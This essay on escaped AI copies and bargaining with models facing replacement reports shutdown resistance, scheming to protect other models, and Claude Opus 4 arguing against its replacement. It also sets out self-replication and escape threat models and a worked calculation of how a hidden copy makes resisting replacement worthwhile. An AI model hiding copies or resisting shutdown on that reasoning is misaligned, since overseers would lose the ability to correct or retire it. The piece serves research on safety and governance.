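METR analyzed this danger early, in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published in November 2024. Vermeer cites it for the scenario in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers and uses the internet to coordinate the copies. Barnett cites METR on systems that could obtain compute, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. In 2024 this was a forecast, but the best models now do much of the technical work in tests. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, a 2026 METR study found that models could also start small unauthorized deployments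 inside all four AI companies it examined.

There is a good case that escaped copies would be weak, conspicuous and manageable. An escaped model can't easily improve itself, because training a better one takes tens of thousands of chips and much expertise. AI companies also release stronger models every few months, which defenders can use. The copies need an income too. Online fraud might provide one, but spending the proceeds on chips every month leaves a trail of accounts and invoices. The more work the copies do, the more people notice them. On this view, a typical escaped model would be a familiar kind of problem, committing petty crime to pay its hosting bills.

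This argument is convincing for a large model that escapes today. Its claim that an escaped agent would fall behind is weaker, because the agent could switch to a better open model whenever one appears. It would always be behind the frontier, but it would not be limited to the abilities it had when it escaped.

Calling the problem "manageable" also assumes that someone is managing it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that once a population of agents is loose across many organizations' machines, no party has the authority to shut all of it down. The company that first deployed the agents may believe it has retired them, while others can still hold it responsible for what they do. This can happen even with a fairly harmless infection. With Conficker, the police caught the criminals and a large alliance blocked the domains, but a million separate owners were left to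 do the cleanup.

Barnett notes that some self-replicating systems might spread to a great many machines and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm. That may change as small models, which are the easiest to hide, keep getting better.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a plan for incidents that nobody stops in time. The first step is to contain the AI by denying it the data centers, networks, power, factories and robots it needs to operate. Authorities would isolate particular systems in the mildest cases, close networks and data centers in more serious ones, and shut down power stations only to prevent an existential disaster. For accidents in which no AI is deliberately resisting, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, which organizations could install now with little political difficulty.

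Containment can leave the AI intact, but someone has to destroy it before the networks come back on. Gruetzemacher calls this step threat neutralization and warns that a hostile AI might leave dormant clones on scattered devices, ready to restart when the restrictions end. He leaves detection and verification outside his framework. But officials deciding when to restore power would need to know whether any clones are left, and every extra day of waiting would deprive the public of food, medicine and electricity.

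## How copying changes a bargain over replacement

Hunting for escaped copies is slow and may never end, so a developer would much rather retire a model that doesn't resist. A ruler who fears his guard might likewise offer the men generous pensions to leave quietly, and both sides might prefer that to a battle. But once the guardsmen have handed in their swords, they can't make him pay, so if they expect him to cheat, they may reject a good deal and fight.

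This is a *commitment problem*, in which two sides fail to reach an agreement that would suit both because nothing would hold one of them to its promise after the other has given up its power. When one side is an AI model, a hidden copy makes the model harder to trust, but stored weights let the developer offer it something that no ruler could offer a soldier.

### Why armies fight on when a deal exists

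War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a way to divide them that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that this holds under very broad conditions. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* illustrates his argument with two imaginary states, Strongland and Weakville, in which Strongland has an 80 percent chance of winning a war. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 by fighting. Strongland can then expect 70 from war (80 minus 10) and Weakville 10 (20 minus 10). Both are better off with any peaceful split that gives Strongland more than 70 and less than 90.

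Rational states may still fight because each has private information about its own strength and a motive to exaggerate it. They may also fight because of a commitment problem. Suppose Weakville agrees to keep territory worth 20 and disband its army. Strongland could then take that territory almost unopposed. Weakville expects to end up with nothing, so it prefers to fight for its 10. Powell (2006) argued that wars over things that seem impossible to divide, such as a holy city, are also commitment problems, because the two sides could draw lots for the city if each trusted the other to accept the result.

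Peace agreements are hardest to enforce after civil wars. After a war between states, both sides keep their armies, so a broken treaty leaves neither much worse off. After a civil war, the country is supposed to have only one army, and the fighters have to disband before neutral police or courts exist. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that this is why only 20 percent of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 percent of wars between states.

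Enemies in civil wars could often agree on terms. They held serious talks in 17 of the 41 wars that Walter studied, and in 94 percent of those cases they drafted at least a ceasefire. In six of the 17, an outside power promised to protect them while they disarmed, and by Walter's count all six wars ended in settlements that lasted at least five years. Nobody made such a promise in the other eleven, and only two of those were settled. These were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, where bands of peasants or hired tribes had done much of the fighting, so the parties had no organized armies of their own to give up.

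Such a guarantee works only if the fighters believe it. Walter thinks the outside power needs its own interest in keeping the peace and enough force to punish whichever side cheats. It also has to show that it is serious, for instance by putting troops at the camps where fighters assemble. In Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), the black rebels signed the 1979 settlement only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops. Both sides also kept a way to leave, since many of the rebels' camps were near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, and white settlers could hold British citizenship.

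Six successes in six wars is an impressive record but a small sample, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to last. Walter also counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, although most histories treat the Lebanese civil war as a single conflict that lasted until 1990. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether guarantees need force behind them. The finding that disarming is the dangerous moment seems more secure than the finding that only soldiers can make it safe.

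### The same problem between a developer and a model

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an advanced AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent. A replacement with an 80 percent overlap would be much more valuable to the owner, who will therefore want to switch the first AI off or reprogram it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives the owner a stronger reason to act fast. They model this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

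In their view, a law against arbitrary shutdown would not solve this, because humans can't credibly promise to keep honoring it as AI becomes more capable. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help much either, since it already expects its owner to switch it off.

Copying makes an AI's promises less credible. Suppose a model agrees to stand down, and its developer stops every known instance. The model may still have left a copy on someone else's server, and the developer can't rule this out for much the same reason that an inspector can't prove a deletion. Even an honest model can't show that it left no copy behind, whereas a discharged guardsman can at least report to the local magistrate every month.

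A hidden copy also makes resistance less risky, because a model that fails to stop its replacement loses only the instances that the developer can reach, whereas a guardsman who joins a failed mutiny loses his life.

Stored weights help the developer because it can stop a model, keep the file and start it again later. It can therefore offer the model a pause instead of an end, whereas a ruler can't put a guardsman to sleep for ten years and wake him with his skills intact. The model then has to trust that the file will be kept. This puts it in a worse position than Walter's rebels, who could at least notice that the government was attacking them, because a stopped model can't notice that someone has deleted its file.

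### A worked example

Suppose a model facing replacement has a 20 percent chance of resisting successfully. Success is worth 100 to it, failure costs it 50, and standing down is worth 0. Resisting then has an expected value of

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20,

so the model does better to stand down. Now suppose it has hidden a copy, which cuts the cost of failure from 50 to 10. The expected value of resisting becomes

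0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12,

and resistance is the better choice, even though the model is no more likely to win. Without the copy, it would need a chance of success above one in three before resisting paid off. With the copy, anything above one in eleven is enough.

The developer can respond by promising to store the weights and run the model again one day. If revival is worth 40 to the model and it gives the promise a 50 percent chance of coming true, standing down is worth 20, which beats 12. The promise doesn't have to be very believable, since any probability above 30 percent would do. But it matters a great deal what happens to the promise if the model resists and fails:

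| Situation | Value of resisting | Value of standing down |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden copy, no offer | −20 | 0 |
| Hidden copy, no offer | 12 | 0 |
| Hidden copy; revival only if the model stands down, believed at 50% | 12 | 20 |
| The same offer, believed at 25% | 12 | 10 |
| Hidden copy; revival whatever the model does, believed at 50% | 28 | 20 |

In the last row, the developer promises to revive the model even if it resists and fails, which makes failure less bad for the model, just as the hidden copy does. Even a kind promise can therefore leave resistance the better choice if it is unconditional.

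The table also leaves out the option of accepting the offer and standing down while keeping the hidden copy. Suppose the copy is worth another 5 to the model as insurance. The developer could say that it will never revive a model found to have kept a copy. Keeping the copy then puts the model at risk of losing revival, which is worth 20 to it, so it should give up the copy if it sees more than a 25 percent chance that someone will find it. The developer still needs to search for hidden copies, because the offer works better when the search is good.

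Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and a real model may not have anything that corresponds to them. The calculation applies only if the model has fairly stable goals, can compare outcomes on one scale, and gives weight to what happens after it stops running. A copy's survival must also count as a partial success, since a hidden copy would be worth nothing to an agent that has to reach its goal itself. The model doesn't have to be conscious, though. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, says the only prerequisite is that AIs "act like they're able to make deals".

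### What models did when told they would be shut down

Current models sometimes resist being switched off, but it is less clear that they do so to survive. The best-known tests come from Palisade, the group that also tested self-replication. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Palisade gave thirteen leading models a list of math problems and counted a model as resisting if it kept answering after it should have been shut down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

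The wording of the instructions also mattered. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that the phrase "You will never run again" in particular seemed to trigger resistance. The worked example would predict more resistance to a permanent shutdown, since a model with no prospect of revival gains nothing by standing down. But Palisade's researchers suspected that the dramatic wording made models think they were in a story. The models also resisted when the instructions made clear that only their computer environment would be turned off. The researchers suspect that training teaches models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions carefully.

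Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested that explanation in a similar setup. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to collect math problems one at a time and submit all the answers at the end. When it asked for the third problem, it learned that its next request would shut the machine down. It made that request immediately in only 7 percent of 1,000 runs. In the others it did something else first, such as submitting its answers early or reading the shutdown program. The figure rose to 84 percent when the researchers told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, and to 100 percent when they said explicitly that this took priority over the math.

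The researchers then told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and it still complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time when given the clearer instructions. If survival had been the main motive, the threat of replacement should have made some difference.

This evidence has limits. Gemini's reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so the model may not have treated the threat of replacement as real. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. A commenter on Google DeepMind's study objected that a model that avoids shutdown to finish a math task is already reasoning in the way that worries people. Being switched off interferes with almost any task, and for now the model gives explicit instructions more weight than finishing the task.

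Later research supports Google DeepMind's first study. In March 2026 the company reported that models schemed or sabotaged to preserve themselves mostly when the prompt stressed how important their goal was, and that the risk dropped to almost nothing without that language, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The article also reports that a Berkeley team disagrees, having found that models would scheme to keep other models from being shut down. The test tasks were also fairly harmless, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out, and most of Palisade's results with the other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

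On the evidence so far, unfinished work is a better explanation than fear of death for why models resist replacement. If that is right, promising to revive a model in ten years may do less to prevent resistance than letting it finish its work or telling it clearly that someone else will.

### Anthropic's promise to keep old weights

Anthropic's November 2025 commitment to keep its old weights is the closest thing so far to a real offer of a pause. It covers released models and, from then on, every model the company uses significantly in-house. One of its stated reasons was safety. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially if the new model did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes turned to harmful ones when the researchers left it no other option. Anthropic hopes to reduce such behavior through training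 and by making retirement less alarming.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it, record any preferences about future models, and store the interview with the weights. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had become attached to particular models. The company wrote a standard procedure and published a support page. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process.

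Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights is incomplete as a bargain, because the company doesn't promise to run them again or to act on the preferences it records. A model would have to guess how likely revival is, and the guarantee could end if the company shut down. The promise also doesn't depend on how the model behaves. That may not be a mistake, because Anthropic can still decide case by case which models to revive, and a company that keeps its word to every model should be easier to believe.

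The best-known objection is that every stored file is one more copy to guard. For that reason, *On model weight preservation* concludes that Anthropic should not have made the promise at all. One reply is that Anthropic could store dangerous weights offline and in isolation, as laboratories store smallpox. This would make theft over a network very difficult, but an employee could still carry the file out. Isolation also weakens the offer, because the more dangerous a model is, the less likely anyone is to take it out of storage. A model that understands this has little reason to value the promise.

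Developers could reduce this conflict by announcing exceptions beforehand. If Anthropic promises to preserve every model and then destroys one it fears, later models may learn of it from their training data and trust its promises less. The company could at least follow a rule such as "we will delete models that can build biological weapons." This rule would offer nothing to the models it covers, but developers probably shouldn't preserve those models as part of a bargain.

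AI researchers often explain resistance to shutdown with the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it is dead. A commenter on Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* pointed out that the robot can't fetch coffee from a vault either. This seems right for any task with a deadline, and it fits the results with Gemini. For an aim without a deadline, such as influencing what the world is like in fifty years, a pause could still be worth a lot.

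Weights also leave out much of what an agent has become. *Model Weight Preservation is not enough* asks what keeping the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5 means to a single instance in a user's chat folder, and argues that companies should also preserve conversations if such systems might be conscious. This matters for bargaining even if they are not conscious, because an agent with months of notes on a project might not treat a fresh instance without those notes as a continuation of itself. The offer would therefore have to include the agent's state. Those files are tiny, but keeping them would mean storing a lot of private information about users.

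*Model weight preservation* calls Anthropic's commitments a good precedent but finds the direct case for storing weights weaker and more philosophically difficult than it first seems. That is probably fair to the welfare argument. As a safety measure, storage is cheap if the model is not very dangerous, and it allows a better offer later.

### Paying a model to cooperate

Other proposals would give an AI something besides its own survival. Salib and Goldstein want the law to let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They expect an AI and humanity to engage in ordinary trade rather than sign a contract not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue after a serious breach. An AI might work on a cancer drug in return for computing power to use on its own goals. Each exchange would leave both sides a little richer, and both would lose the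 gains from all future exchanges if they fought. An AI with property would also have something a court could take away.

A model about to be retired has few exchanges left to lose. This would weaken Salib and Goldstein's proposal at the moment of replacement, unless the model could keep its property and have somebody spend it on its behalf. The proposal also carries the risk that AIs would use their rights to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than it seems, because rights strong enough to affect an AI's behavior would usually push it toward peace.

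Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, focuses on models that secretly have the wrong goals but are too weak to take over. The paper counts a model as too weak if it has at most a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such a model expects a more capable one, which may not share its goals, to replace it, so it has little to gain from waiting. The developer would offer to compensate it for admitting that it is misaligned, revealing security holes and no longer sabotaging safety research.

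The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests within limits, so the model would have to trust the foundation more than the company. The foundation would play the role that outside powers played in the civil wars Walter studied. It has no troops, but it could hold the money from the start and take the company to court. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools to examine the old model and check whether it had kept its side of the deal. The foundation would have to make sure that somebody stored the model's weights and records of its actions for that check, so the objection about guarding copies applies to payments too.

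Copying also makes it harder to tell who has agreed to what. One instance can accept an offer while a thousand others know nothing about it. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal, so that later instances know its terms. But a copy that escaped before this training would not know the terms and might have no reason to consider itself bound by them. Rewarding the wrong copies would also fail, like punishing the wrong twin in the example from Arbel and colleagues.

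Finnveden shows how much distrust can reduce the value of an offer to an AI. Suppose humans sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources. He guesses that they would keep their word half the time, and that the AI would discount the offer by another half because it can't be sure that the evidence it sees is real. The offer is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent of all resources, to the AI. Even though humans would have promised half of all resources, that is only slightly more than the AI could expect from a takeover attempt with a 10 percent chance of success.

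Smaller offers may be enough for some AIs. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers models that prefer a smaller certain gain to a gamble on a larger one. If an AI values resources by their square root, a guaranteed quarter of everything is worth as much to it as a 50 percent chance of getting it all. An AI that values every unit equally would demand half. Other AIs might want only a good score from a grader, or not to be retired. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends granting such wishes, but warns that this can't keep people safe once the AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity.

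Some AIs may want control over every future copy of themselves. According to Finnveden, they might need their developer to agree to this and not release the weights too widely. A leak would make such an offer worthless, because the developer could no longer control who runs the model. An escaped copy can therefore leave the developer unable to trust the model or to keep its own promises.

All of these proposals depend on the model believing what it is told, and it has good reasons not to. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them, and that developers control most of what a model sees. A company could also hear a model's confession, wipe the model's memory and keep the information without paying. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden proposes that companies state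 when they will be honest with AIs, including a rule never to deceive them about deals. A model would probably learn about such a policy in training and could compare it with what the company had done.

One commenter on Finnveden's notes worried that promises about the distant future could make things worse, since no company can guarantee that it will still be able to keep them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favors deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. For a model facing replacement, that could mean time to finish its current task, or a change that it requests in its retirement interview and can see made before it stops running. These small offers would do little to tempt a model with a good chance of taking over, but they would give later models a record of kept promises.
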